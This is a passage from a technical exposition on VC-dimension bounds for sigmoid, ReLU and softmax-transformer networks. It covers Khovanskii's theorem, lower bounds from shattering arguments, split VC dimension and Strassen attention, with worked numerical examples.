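The proof removes one exponential at a time. In eˣ = x + 2, replacing eˣ with a new variable y turns the solutions into the points where the line y = x + 2 meets the curve y = eˣ. This curve is one of the family y = c·eˣ with c > 0, which fills the upper half of the plane. Between two neighbouring crossings, the line must be tangent to some curve in the family, just as a differentiable function must have a flat point between two neighbouring zeros. The curve through (x, y) has slope y there and the line has slope 1, so they are tangent when y = 1, an equation with no exponential. The line has only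 one such point, (−1, 1), so it crosses y = eˣ at most twice.

Lotz and Natarajan (2026), in *Khovanskiĭ's Bézout-Type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions*, give a self-contained proof along these lines. In several variables, the tangency condition is a determinant whose degree is roughly the sum of the degrees of the other equations. Each removal adds one such equation, so the next determinant has about twice the degree. Over q removals, the doublings contribute 2^(0+1+…+(q−1)), which is the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2).

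The step only requires the derivative of the removed function to be a polynomial in the variables, the function itself and the functions still to be removed. Functions built in this way are called Pfaffian. The sigmoid σ is Pfaffian because its derivative is σ − σ², and tanh is because its derivative is 1 − tanh². The arctangent needs a chain of two functions, since its derivative, 1/(1 + x²), has to come first in the chain.

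### From pieces to a VC dimension

*Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (Karpinski and Macintyre, 1997) combined Khovanskii's bound with Warren's sum. Suppose a Boolean formula decides the answer on each example from the signs of s smooth functions. As in Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem, s counts the functions before we substitute examples, so m examples produce ms functions of the parameters.

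Now suppose a number B has the following property. Whenever we choose at most W of these functions and set each equal to a constant, and the solutions form a smooth set of the expected dimension, that set has at most B pieces. Then the VC dimension is at most

2 log₂ B + (16 + 2 log₂ s)W.

For the proof, shift each surface in both directions, as in the three-valued form of Warren's bound. The sum over subsets then bounds the number of labellings by B(2esm/W)^W. If the class shatters m examples, this is at least 2^m. There are two cases:

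- If m is at most 4esW, the bracket is at most 8e²s², which gives m ≤ log₂ B + (6 + 2 log₂ s)W.
- If m is larger than 4esW, the bracket is below (m/W)². Once m also exceeds 16W, (m/W)² is below 2^(m/(2W)), which leaves m < 2 log₂ B.

For polynomials of degree d, Anthony and Bartlett's value B = 2(2d)^W makes the general theorem's bound 2W log₂(ds) + 18W + 2. Goldberg and Jerrum's bound is 2W log₂(ds) + 8.9W, so the general theorem's is worse only in its constants.

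### Sigmoid networks

The output of a sigmoid network is a single smooth function, so s = 1 and only B remains to be found. Khovanskii's bound allows only exponentials of linear functions, but a deep network has exponentials inside exponentials. Karpinski and Macintyre remove the nesting by giving each unit two new variables, its input z and its output u. One equation sets z equal to the weighted sum of the earlier u's plus the bias, and the other is u(1 + e^(−z)) = 1, so every exponent is linear in a single variable.

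The new variables take different values on different examples, and B concerns up to W examples at once, so a network with U units needs up to UW exponentials. Khovanskii's first factor adds about (UW)²/2 to log₂ B, so the VC dimension is at most (UW)² plus smaller terms. Since U is at most W, this is at most of order W⁴.

The 13-parameter network from the ReLU count has four units. If its hidden units are sigmoids, the full formula bounds its VC dimension by about 4,460, compared with 178 from the layer-by-layer theorem for ReLU. For the network with nine million parameters and nine hidden layers, (UW)² is about 6.6 × 10²¹, compared with 1.25 billion for ReLU.

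The bound was still an advance. In 1993, Macintyre and Sontag had used results from mathematical logic to show that the VC dimension of sigmoid networks is finite, but their method gave no useful estimate of its size. Wolfgang Maass had listed the existence of a polynomial bound as an open problem. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) has since extended the result to networks that process graphs, also with a bound of order W⁴.

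### The lower bound and the gap

Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, proved that the VC dimension of a sigmoid network with W weights can be of order W². They start with a bit-extraction network of threshold and linear units that shatters n² points with 19n − 13 weights. For n = 100, that is 10,000 points and 1,887 weights.

They then replace every unit with a sigmoid. For small ε, σ(x/ε) is close to 0 for negative x and close to 1 for positive x, so it imitates a threshold. The sigmoid is almost straight near zero, so (σ(εx) − ½)/(ε/4) is close to x. With ε = 0.01 and x = 2, this gives 1.99993. On a finite set of points, a small enough ε changes no answer, and the replacement at most doubles the number of weights. The argument works for any activation that has different limits at plus and minus infinity and a nonzero slope somewhere.

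This leaves a gap between W² and W⁴, much of which Karpinski and Macintyre expected to close. They suspected that the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2) could be lowered to about 2^(q log q), which would reduce the VC bound to order UW log(UW). In a companion note, *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks*, they attributed the quadratic term to removing exponentials one at a time and wrote that they were working on removing them all at once. For networks with a single parameter, they could already replace the quadratic term with one linear in the number of units, using a method that goes back to G. H. Hardy.

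No one has yet improved the general bound. In *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bézout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions*, Bickerton, Harrison and colleagues (2026) examined each parameter of the bound separately. They found that the bound grows at the right rate with the degrees, but probably far too fast with q, the number of functions in the chain. For example, the bound for e^(eˣ) = x² + 5x + 5 is 64, but the equation has three solutions. They also show that no bound can grow more slowly than 2^q, and they write that any improvement to the general theorem "would constitute a major breakthrough". A bound of 2^(O(q)) would lower the upper bound on VC dimension to order UW, which is at most W² and would match Koiran and Sontag's examples.

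Current work still uses the 1997 bound. *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems* relies on it for tanh networks, and *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives no stronger bound for sigmoid networks of general depth.

### Deep softmax transformers

Softmax attention contains the sigmoid. If a head attends to two positions with scores 0 and z, the second gets weight e^z/(1 + e^z), which is σ(z). Yang and colleagues chose hard attention for this reason. Dooley and colleagues kept softmax, along with many layers, layer normalisation and ReLU units, and used the general theorem of Karpinski and Macintyre. They show that, for a fixed architecture, the VC dimension is O(T⁴) in the sequence length T (their n).

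The proof has to turn the transformer into equations that Khovanskii's theorem accepts.

1. **ReLU units.** The function max(0, x) is not smooth, so they split the answer into cases, one for each on/off combination of the ReLU units. With d such units per position and L layers, there are 2^(dLT) cases. Each case has its own smooth output function and dLT conditions that check whether the case applies. This makes s about 2^(dLT) · dLT, so log₂ s grows only in proportion to T.
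2. **Attention.** For every pair of positions i and j, one new variable holds the score and another holds the attention weight. The equation for the weight is: weight × (sum of the exponentials of i's scores) = exponential of the score of j. This removes the division, and each exponent is again a single variable.
3. **Layer normalisation.** The square root of a positive quantity v becomes z², where z is a new variable with z⁴ = v. Using z² guarantees a positive root. Another new variable stands for the quotient and satisfies quotient × z² = numerator.
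4. **Later layers.** The outputs of a layer are now polynomials in the variables, so the same steps apply to the next layer. An exponential of a ratio of exponentials never appears.

Both z and −z satisfy z⁴ = v, so the new variables do not have unique values, although Dooley and colleagues state that they do. The enlarged system therefore contains several copies of each solution, but the extra copies can only add pieces, so the bound on the original set still holds.

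Each head in each layer has about T² pairs of positions, and we need a copy of the variables for each of up to W functions. With the architecture fixed, there are O(T²) new variables and O(T²) exponentials. Khovanskii's theorem gives log₂ B = O(T⁴), because the bound on log₂ B includes the square of q, the number of exponentials. The other term, (16 + 2 log₂ s)W, is of order T.

The hard-attention bound, O(LW log(TW)), depends explicitly on W, L and T. The softmax bound is stated in terms of the sequence length T alone, and its constant contains the square of the product of W and the total number of heads. For the transformer with a million parameters, 12 blocks of eight heads and T = 1,000, the leading term of the softmax bound is about 2.3 × 10²⁷, while the hard-attention bound is 1.02 billion. Doubling T multiplies the softmax bound by 16 but barely changes the hard-attention bound.

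Much of this difference may come from the proof. Dooley and colleagues' best lower bound is of order T. Their construction uses a fixed set of weights that counts the 1s in a string and then looks up the answer for that count in the positional encoding. By changing the encoding, we can give any labels to T strings that contain 1, 2, …, T ones respectively.

This comparison is loose because the lower bound uses T adjustable numbers in the encoding, while the T⁴ bound assumes that W stays fixed as T grows. If the encoding is adjustable, W grows in proportion to T, the number of exponentials rises to order T³, and the same proof gives T⁶. If the encoding is fixed, the lookup construction for hard attention still gives a lower bound of order LW log T, since softmax with large enough scores approximates hard attention on any finite list of examples. For a fixed encoding, the growth in T is therefore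 between log T and T⁴.

### Functions and bits out of reach

A fixed transformer architecture with finite VC dimension cannot compute every function. Dooley and colleagues apply this to symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols and strings of length T, there are (T + 5 choose 5) possible lists of counts, or about T⁵/120. If we choose one string for each list, then for any labels we give these strings, some symmetric function produces them, so the class of symmetric functions has VC dimension of order T⁵. For long enough strings, this exceeds the architecture's bound of order T⁴, so the architecture cannot compute some symmetric functions.

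There are only countably many architectures, so we can assign each its own length and choose a function that it cannot compute at that length. Together these choices define one symmetric function over six symbols that no transformer computes at every length. These lengths can be very large, since with the constant from the million-parameter example, T⁵/120 exceeds the bound only from around 3 × 10¹⁷ positions.

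Over two symbols, by contrast, transformers can compute every symmetric function if the encoding may depend on the function. Dooley and colleagues state that their six-symbol result also covers encodings chosen freely for each length. The T⁴ bound doesn't support this claim, because such encodings raise the bound back to T⁶, and the argument then needs eight symbols.

In their other application, a transformer receives a real number x between 0 and 1 at the first position and must output its b-th binary digit. As in the limit on bit extraction, the digit alternates as x grows, so the values of x whose digit is 1 form 2^(b−1) separate pieces. Khovanskii's theorem limits a fixed transformer to 2^(O(T⁴)) pieces, so it cannot read the b-th digit if b grows faster than T⁴, even if its weights are designed for that one digit.

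Exact real weights can still be powerful. Dooley and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer that averages the input bits and compares the result with a single stored number. If that number is the probability that a randomly generated program halts, the transformer recognises a set of strings that no computer program can decide. But it uses the number only for this comparison and never extracts its distant digits.

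The limit on digits applies to transformers built from sums, products, quotients, roots, exponentials and ReLU units, but not to those that also use rounding, which can pick out a digit in very few steps.

### One weight that fits any labels

Khovanskii's theorem doesn't apply to the sine on the whole line. The sine is zero infinitely often, and the derivatives of the sine and cosine each involve the other function, so there is no function that we can remove first. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an example of infinite VC dimension with one parameter w, where the answer on x is yes if sin(wx) is negative. This example can be worked out explicitly.

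Take the points xᵢ = 2^(−i) for i = 1, …, m, and let bᵢ be 1 if we want yes at xᵢ and 0 if we want no. Set

w = 2π(½ + b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃ + … + 2^(m−1)bₘ).

When w is multiplied by 2^(−i), the labels after the i-th contribute multiples of 2π, which don't affect the sine. The i-th label contributes πbᵢ, and the earlier labels and the ½ together contribute an amount strictly between 0 and π. The angle is therefore in the upper half of the circle if bᵢ = 0 and in the lower half if bᵢ = 1, so sin(wxᵢ) is negative exactly when bᵢ = 1.

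For the labels 1, 0, 1, the formula gives w = 2π(½ + 1 + 4) = 11π.

| Point x | Angle 11πx | Angle after removing multiples of 2π | Sine | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.5π | 1.5π | −1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2.75π | 0.75π | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 1.375π | 1.375π | −0.92 | 1 |

This works for every m, so the VC dimension is infinite, but the weight has to grow to about 2^m times 2π. If we restrict w to between 0 and 1,000 and x to between 0 and 1, the sine is zero at no more than 319 values of w for each example. The m examples then have at most 636m + 2 labellings, so the VC dimension is at most 13. The construction shatters seven points within that range.

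A smooth, S-shaped activation doesn't rule out infinite VC dimension either. Karpinski and Macintyre cite a 1992 result by Sontag that networks can have it even when their activation is increasing and has a convergent power series.

### Small networks that fit everything

*Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) calls activations superexpressive if a network of fixed size that uses them can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy by changing only its weights. The paper uses Khovanskii's bounds to show that most common activations, those without a sine or cosine, are not superexpressive.

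Any network class with this property has infinite VC dimension. For any finite set of distinct points with yes/no labels, some continuous function equals 1 at the points labeled yes and −1 at the points labeled no. A network within ½ of that function has the correct sign at every point. *Approximation Rates and VC-Dimension Bounds for (P)ReLU MLP Mixture of Experts* (2024) draws the same conclusion for a family with at most 15 layers and argues that such networks are not a suitable standard of comparison for learning.

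Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, show that for d ≥ 2 inputs, a network with d + 1 hidden units and 3d + 3 parameters is enough for arbitrary accuracy. No network with d or fewer hidden units can achieve this, whatever its depth and for essentially any activation.

The network divides the input space into a grid. The d units of the first layer round the coordinates down, and a weighted sum combines the results into the number of a grid cell. The last hidden unit adds this number to one enormous stored integer, whose digits are the function's values on all the cells, and outputs the digit for the current cell. It can do this because the activation is a step function whose values are the digits of every whole number in every base, one after another along the line. The layer-by-layer theorem does not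 apply because it requires finitely many breakpoints, and this activation has infinitely many.

With two inputs, the network has nine parameters. On a grid of 10,000 cells, the integer it stores has about 133,000 binary digits. Cheng and colleagues also construct networks with d + 3 hidden units from a more ordinary activation that combines rounding with an exponential.

Using only nine parameters doesn't make the function any simpler. Cheng and colleagues show that approximating functions with bounded slope to accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) bits in total, however few parameters store them, and one of their networks achieves this rate.

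A bound on the VC dimension therefore requires both a parameter count and a limit on how often the answers can change as the parameters move. This limit comes from the degree for polynomials and from Khovanskii's theorem for exponentials. Without such a limit, the only general bound is the number of bits used to store the parameters, which is 288 for nine 32-bit parameters.

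## Proving that a network is too small for a task

An upper bound on a network's VC dimension also gives a lower bound on the size it needs for a task. If the task requires an architecture to produce all 2^m labellings of some m examples, the architecture's VC dimension is at least m, so it needs enough parameters W for the upper bound to be at least m. The main step is to find a large set of examples that the task forces the architecture to shatter.

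### Approximating every smooth function

Warren proved his theorem for this purpose. The task is to approximate, to within ε everywhere, any function of q inputs between 0 and 1 whose partial derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value. The number s measures the smoothness of these functions. We ask how many parameters an architecture needs to do this for every such function, when its weights can be chosen separately for each one.

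1. Lay a grid with spacing r over the inputs. It has about r^(−q) points.
2. Put a bump at each grid point, a small hill that falls to zero before it reaches the neighbouring bumps. Making a bump narrower makes its derivatives larger, so the limits on the derivatives allow a height of order r^s.
3. Turn each bump up or down as we like. The bumps don't overlap, so their sum still has smoothness s, and every labelling of the grid points has its own sum.
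4. Choose r of order ε^(1/s), so that the bumps are slightly higher than ε. A network within ε of the sum then has the right sign at every grid point. The architecture therefore shatters on the order of ε^(−q/s) points.
5. Compare this number with an upper bound on the VC dimension and solve for W.

For ReLU networks of any depth, the VC dimension is at most of order W², so W must be at least of order ε^(−q/(2s)). If the depth is fixed at L, the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W, so W must be at least of order ε^(−q/s)/(L log(1/ε)). Dmitry Yarotsky derived lower bounds of both kinds in 2017.

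For two inputs, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, ε^(−q/s) is 10⁴, so W is of order 100 if the depth is unrestricted. To get actual numbers, we can use cones of slope 1 as bumps. A cone of height 0.01 has radius 0.01, so the grid spacing is 0.02 and there are 51² = 2,601 points. The table compares this count with the single-formula theorem for any depth and with the layer-by-layer theorem for three layers.

| Error ε | Grid points | Fewest parameters, any depth | Fewest parameters, three layers |
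|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,601 | 26 | 61 |
| 0.0001 | 25,010,001 | 2,804 | about 301,000 |

Reducing the error by a factor of 100 multiplies the first bound by about 100 and the second by about 5,000. Very deep networks can achieve the slower growth. Jonathan Siegel reports in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that networks of fixed width and growing depth reach an error of order W^(−2s/q), which matches the depth-free lower bound. Classical approximation methods reach only W^(−s/q).

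The ratio q/s determines how fast the required number of parameters grows as ε shrinks. With ten inputs and ε = 0.01, the depth-free bound is of order 10¹⁰ for s = 1 and of order 10 for s = 10. These bounds apply to the worst case over the whole set of functions, and a particular function may need far fewer parameters.

*Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) applies the argument to networks whose weights are not all free. A fixed affine map computes the P weights from M adjustable numbers, as when a network shares weights or trains only within a fixed subspace. An s below 1 means that f changes by at most the s-th power of the distance between inputs. For s between 0 and 1, the best possible worst-case error is of order (P·min(M, P))^(−s/q), provided M is at least 4 and P is large enough.

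The lower bound comes from substituting the affine map into the network's polynomials, which keep their degree but now have only M variables. With at most P units, the single-formula count then gives a VC dimension of order MP. For two inputs, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the product MP must be of order 10⁴. Ignoring constants, 100 free weights would meet this requirement, and so would 2,500 weights generated from four numbers. Those four numbers would need very many digits, and the best choice of them can change abruptly when the target function changes slightly.

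M is a meaningful count only if the map that produces the weights is simple. A line has as many points as P-dimensional space, so some map produces every possible weight vector from a single number. Some continuous maps do this too.

### Memorising labels

If an architecture can fit every yes/no labeling of N examples, it shatters them, so its VC dimension is at least N. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most of order W², so W must be at least of order √N. With the constants of the single-formula theorem, a million examples require at least 558 parameters at any depth. For three layers, the layer-by-layer theorem raises this minimum to about 14,500.

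These figures assume exact real numbers. If each parameter has 32 bits, W parameters have at most 2^(32W) settings, so fitting a million arbitrary labels requires at least 31,250 parameters in any architecture. Fitting N labels with only about √N parameters requires many more bits per parameter, as in bit extraction.

In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2025) study how many parameters a transformer needs to memorize labels for N sequences of n tokens each. In their first setting, each sequence has one label, which the transformer outputs at the last position. They show that √N parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, almost regardless of n. The token vectors must not be too long or too close together, and their dimension must be at most of order √N. The model has no positional encoding, so two sequences must have the same label if they end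 in the same token and differ only in the order of their earlier tokens.

Their transformer has width 14 and a single attention layer, which only takes an average. It works in three steps:

1. A ReLU network turns each token into a number. At most N different token vectors are enough to tell N sequences apart by how often each occurs, so the network can output zero for all the others.
2. The attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence. A suitable choice of the numbers gives each collection of tokens its own average.
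3. A second ReLU network reads the average and the last token, and looks up the label.

The matching lower bound of order √N holds for softmax attention, although we have no VC bound of order W² for softmax transformers. Kajitsuka and Sato prove it using sequences that repeat one token n times. All the values in such a sequence are equal, so their weighted average is that same value whatever the softmax weights are. On these inputs the transformer is equivalent to a ReLU network with no more parameters, so the W² bound for ReLU networks applies. The proof covers any transformer that can memorise every well-separated set of N sequences, because those sets include the repetitive ones. A smaller softmax transformer might still shatter some other set of N sequences.

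In the second setting, every token has its own label, so there are nN labels. About √(nN) parameters are enough. For 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of 1,000, compared with about 32 for one label per sequence. The lower bound, √(nN/log(nN)), is proved only for hard attention. The proof works by counting regions block by block, as in the VC bound for hard-attention transformers. Kajitsuka and Sato leave open whether softmax attention could use fewer parameters.

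### Points that are extremely close together

The √N constructions require the examples to be well separated. Order N parameters are enough for a ReLU network even without that condition, because we can project the points onto a line so that no two coincide and then fit a function with about N straight pieces. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that at least (N − 1)/2 parameters are necessary if the network must handle every set of N distinct points. Siegel shows how close the points have to be for order N parameters to be necessary.

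His proof applies Warren's bound to many more than N points. Suppose that N is even and that an architecture shatters every set of N points chosen from K equally spaced points between 0 and 1.

1. Group the K points into K/2 neighbouring pairs. Choose any N/2 pairs and require a yes on the left point and a no on the right point of each.
2. A ReLU network with fixed weights and one input has a limited number of straight pieces, so its answer changes at most A times along the line. It therefore gives yes-no on at most A pairs, and one labelling of the K points can meet at most (A choose N/2) of these requirements.
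3. There are (K/2 choose N/2) requirements. The architecture must therefore produce at least (K/(4A))^(N/2) labellings of the K points.
4. By Warren's bound, it can produce at most (BK)^W of them, where B depends on the architecture and not on K.

As K grows, the left side grows like K^(N/2) and the right side like K^W, so W must be at least N/2 in the limit. A and B are at most exponential in W, so nearly the same bound holds when K is only exponentially large in N. Siegel obtains W ≥ N/6 for ReLU networks that shatter every set of N points with spacing e^(−cN), for some constant c. For activations with pieces of higher degree, the proof needs a spacing of e^(−cN²).

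Data with spacing e^(−cN) do not occur in practice. With c = 1 and N = 1,000, the spacing is about 10^(−434), far below the smallest positive number in the 64-bit floating-point format. If the spacing shrinks only like a power of N, about √N parameters suffice. For spacings in between, the number of parameters needed is unknown. The best known construction uses about √(N/log N) · log(1/δ) parameters for spacing δ, which reaches N when δ is about e^(−√(N log N)), but the lower bound of order N applies only when δ is as small as e^(−cN).

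The theorem also gives a lower bound on the approximation error when the target functions' derivatives of order q are limited only on average, meaning that the integral of their absolute value is at most 1. We can then make a bump as narrow as we like without making it lower, so we can place bumps on a set of about 6W points that the network fails to shatter, however close together they are. With N bumps, each has a height of order 1/N, so the error is at least of order 1/W. If the derivatives of order q were bounded everywhere, very deep networks would reach an error of order 1/W².

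### Treating part of the input as parameters

The first two uses concern architectures that must handle many functions or labellings. We can also choose a particular function and show that it is hard by treating part of its input as the parameters. The counting argument for attention heads proved that most functions are hard but did not identify one.

The selection function takes an address and a list of n data bits, and returns the bit at that address. For example, if the data is 0110 and addresses start at zero, the bit at address 2 is 1. Suppose a network with fixed weights computes this function.

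1. Take the n addresses as the examples and the data bits as the parameters. The answers on the n examples are then the data bits themselves. Every labelling occurs, so this class shatters all n addresses.
2. Find how many numbers carry the data into the network. A gate that reads the input computes a weighted sum, and the data bits contribute a single number to it, which simply shifts the gate's bias. With h such gates, the data act through h numbers, even if n is much larger.
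3. Bound the VC dimension of the network when only these h biases vary, and require the bound to be at least n.

In 1996, Pascal Koiran applied this method to sigmoid networks, using Karpinski and Macintyre's general bound. With h gates and at most h adjustable biases, that bound is of order h⁴, so computing selection takes at least on the order of n^(1/4) gates. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* raises this lower bound to n/log n for depth-two networks, which have one hidden layer and an output gate.

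The improvement comes from going back to polynomials. Clearing the denominators, as for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, turns the answer at each address into the sign of a polynomial of degree h in h variables, one for each bias. With n addresses, Warren's bound on the labellings is 2(2e·h·n/h)^h = 2(2en)^h, which must be at least 2ⁿ. For n = 1,024, the network therefore needs at least 83 hidden gates, while the fourth root of 1,024 is less than 6.

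The result is nearly optimal, because a depth-two sigmoid network can compute selection with a number of gates proportional to n. Deeper networks can do it with about √n gates, and the best known lower bound for them is still Koiran's n^(1/4).

### One softmax layer cannot follow two references

Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, applies the same idea to a transformer with one softmax head. The transformer receives a list φ(1), …, φ(n) of whole numbers from 1 to n and must decide whether φ(φ(1)) equals 1. An extra token with fixed content attends to the list, and a small ReLU network turns the head's output into the answer.

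Let a = φ(1) be the example, and let the other n − 1 entries be the parameters. If each parameter is 1 or 2, the answer is yes exactly when entry a is 1. This is the selection function again, so the class shatters the n − 1 examples a = 2, …, n.

The query is fixed, so each list entry contributes its own term to the softmax. The head's output has the form (x + y)/(p + q), where the vector x and the number p come from the first entry, and y and q come from the others. If the vectors have d coordinates, the n − 1 parameter entries affect the output only through the d + 1 numbers in y and q. As in the counting argument for a single softmax layer, we can let these numbers take any real values, which removes the exponentials.

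Kozachinskiy then uses Goldberg and Jerrum's running-time theorem to bound the VC dimension by a polynomial in d and the size of the output network. For d = 16 and an output network with one layer of 32 ReLU units, that theorem allows lists of up to roughly 80,000 entries. We can do better by counting directly. After multiplying by the positive denominator p + q, every ReLU condition is linear in the 17 variables, and so is the output once we know which units are on. With m examples, there are at most

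2(2e·32m/17)¹⁷ · 2(2em/17)¹⁷

labellings. This is below 2^m from m = 313 on, so the layer cannot solve the task for lists of more than 313 entries, however precise its weights are.

Earlier proofs of this kind treated the two parts of the input as belonging to two people and counted the bits they would have to exchange. That argument works only if the transformer's numbers have few bits. The new proof allows exact real numbers but needs a limit on the size of the output network, because with unlimited precision, one softmax layer can pack the whole input into a single number, and a large enough output network could then compute any function of it.

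The content of the reading token also matters. Dooley and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can look up the bit at a queried position in a string. If the reading token holds the address, its query depends on the address, so every score mixes the example with the data and the formula (x + y)/(p + q) no longer separates them. In the composition task, the layer has to find the address φ(1) in the list before it can use that address.

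### Split VC dimension

Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, turn this method into a measure of a single function's complexity. For a yes/no function of n symbols, each division of the n positions into two groups defines a class of functions. Each way of filling the first group is an example, and each way of filling the second group is a parameter setting. The function's split VC dimension is the largest VC dimension among these classes.

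The theorem covers a transformer with one standard softmax layer whose answer appears at an extra token with fixed content. The largest of the embedding dimension, the number of heads and the size of the output network must be at least some fixed power of the split VC dimension. With H heads, the second group of positions affects the output through H(d + 1) numbers, and the rest of the proof is the same as for one head.

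One application is Match 3. The input is n whole numbers from 1 to m − 1, and the task at position i is to decide whether there are positions j and k such that the numbers at i, j and k add up to a multiple of m. Kozachinskiy and colleagues set the first number to 1 and look only at the answer at that position, which is yes if two other numbers add up to one less than a multiple of m. They split the remaining numbers into two halves and take m to be twice their count.

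For n = 5 and m = 8, the two examples are the first halves (2, 1) and (1, 4). The second half (5, 1) gives a yes on the first example, because 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, and a no on the second, because no two of the numbers 1, 4 and 5 (or one taken twice) sum to 7 or 15. In general, the i-th example has 2i in place i and 1 elsewhere, and the second half has m − 1 − 2i in place i for a yes and 1 for a no. Two numbers from these lists therefore sum to one less than a multiple of m only when they are 2i and its partner, m − 1 − 2i. The published proof does not cover the partners of other examples, but they cause no false matches. Match 3 thus has a split VC dimension of at least (n − 1)/2 for odd n.

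The theorem also covers the composition of two relations, such as finding which researchers share a co-author. Two layers are enough to compose functions, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues know of no constant number of layers that is enough to compose relations.

The method gives no useful lower bound for some tasks, such as recognising palindromes. Once we fix the second half of a string, only one first half makes it a palindrome, so no two first halves can both get a yes, and the VC dimension is 1. One softmax layer can compute a number whose decimal digits record the differences between matching positions, and a small output network can check whether that number is zero. When the precision is low, however, counting the bits exchanged between two people does give a lower bound for palindromes.

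### Strassen attention

The lower bound depends on the softmax sums splitting into one part for each group of positions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues designed a form of attention in which they don't. In Strassen attention, position i scores pairs of positions (j, k) with

fᵢ·gⱼ + gⱼ·hₖ + hₖ·fᵢ,

where f, g and h are three learned linear functions of the token vectors. It then averages the coordinate-by-coordinate products of the values at j and k. The middle term can link a token in one group to a token in the other. To compose functions, the layer uses a score that is highest when j is the position x asks about and k is the position that j's entry refers to. It thereby follows both references at once.

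Scoring all pairs for every position directly would take on the order of n³ steps. Fast matrix multiplication can compute the softmax sums in about n^2.372 steps, times the embedding dimension. This works because the exponential of the score is a product of three factors, each of which depends on only two of the three positions, so the sums are entries of products of n-by-n matrices. One layer of constant size can solve all the tasks above.

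To test whether training finds such solutions, Kozachinskiy and colleagues compared one-layer models with four kinds of attention. Two were standard and Strassen attention. The others were third-order attention, which scores triples without the shortcut, and triangular attention, which works on tables. The tasks were function composition, relation composition, Match 3 and a variant of relation composition in which the two intermediate people must be different but belong to the same group. Each task had 50,000 examples, a tenth of them held out to measure accuracy. They also measured training time and passes through the data per minute, and reported medians over eight runs.

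Only Strassen and third-order attention reached high accuracy on all four tasks, and Strassen attention took less training time to reach its peak on each. Triangular attention was fastest on relation composition because the task's table structure is built into the mechanism. Standard attention was clearly less accurate than Strassen attention on every task.

These results do not directly test the theorem, because the inputs were short. The lists for function composition had 25 to 30 entries, and the standard model had one head and 16 dimensions. For the layer in the worked example, which has the same number of heads and dimensions, our count excludes only lists of more than 313 entries. Poor accuracy on 30 entries could therefore come from training as well as from a lack of capacity. In Match 3, the researchers built the 50,000 sequences from at most 5,000 originals and reordered copies of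 them, so most held-out sequences had a reordered copy in the training data.

### Why the bound for deep softmax transformers excludes nothing

Dooley and colleagues extend the split method to softmax transformers with any fixed number of layers. Their proof that the VC dimension is O(n⁴) involves k times as many exponentials when k of the n input vectors act as parameters, which raises the bound to O(k²n⁴). Since k is at most n, the split VC dimension of a fixed trained transformer is O(n⁶).

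Over a finite alphabet, every function satisfies a much stronger bound than the transformer's. To shatter V examples, a class needs at least 2^V different parameter settings. Here each setting is a string of at most n symbols, and an alphabet of size S has at most Sⁿ such strings. The split VC dimension of any function is therefore at most n log₂ S. With 1,000 positions and 50,000 possible tokens, that is about 15,600, while n⁶ is 10¹⁸. No function can exceed the transformer's bound, so the bound cannot rule out any function.

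Even alphabets that grow with the input don't help much. In function composition, the entries range from 1 to n, and the limit is n log₂ n. Dooley and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the inputs be real numbers, which have infinitely many values. For finite alphabets, the method would need an upper bound on the split VC dimension of deep transformers that grows more slowly than n. No such bound exists, because their one-layer lookup already has a split VC dimension of order n. A valid bound could at most exclude functions whose split VC dimension exceeds the transformer's by a constant or logarithmic factor.

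## When the parameters outnumber the examples

The counting method can prove that a network is too small because we can choose as many examples as we like. But a training set has a fixed size, and it often has fewer examples than the network has parameters. In that case the method gives no guarantee about new cases.

### Too few polynomials for Warren's bound

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The network has three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and 1,735,178 parameters, or about 35 per image. The theory covers yes/no classifiers, so we replace the ten outputs with one, which leaves 1,730,561 parameters in four layers.

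In the layer-by-layer count, each hidden layer contributes 512 polynomials per image, or 25.6 million for the 50,000 images, so Warren's bound applies. The last step has only one polynomial per image, which gives 50,000 polynomials of degree 4 in 1.73 million variables and violates the condition m ≥ W. Within each region we can claim only the trivial bound of 2^50,000 labellings, and multiplying by the number of regions makes the total larger. If we ignored the condition, the formula would give about 2^(−1,160,000), which would mean that the network cannot produce even one labelling.

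A sharper theorem would not always help, because the trivial bound of 2^m labellings for m inputs is sometimes exact. A linear classifier with W parameters can produce all 2^m labellings of m ≤ W points in general position. Similarly, 1,048,575 attention heads, with about 86 million parameters in total, are enough to compute every function of 20 bits. They can therefore produce every labelling of the roughly one million possible inputs, so any upper bound below 2^m would be false.

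### How many examples per parameter

With as many examples as parameters (m = W), Warren's bound is 2(2ed)^W, which is still more than 2^W. The bound falls below 2^m only when m exceeds the upper bound on the VC dimension. For ReLU networks and hard-attention transformers, this requires roughly L log₂ W examples per parameter.

For the four-layer image network, the theorem with effective depth gives a threshold of about 116 million images, or 67 per parameter. CIFAR-10 is too small by a factor of 2,300. Above that threshold the count is informative but still weak. To bring the bound √((2/m) ln G(m)) on the average gap between true and training error down to 0.1, we need about 22 billion images.

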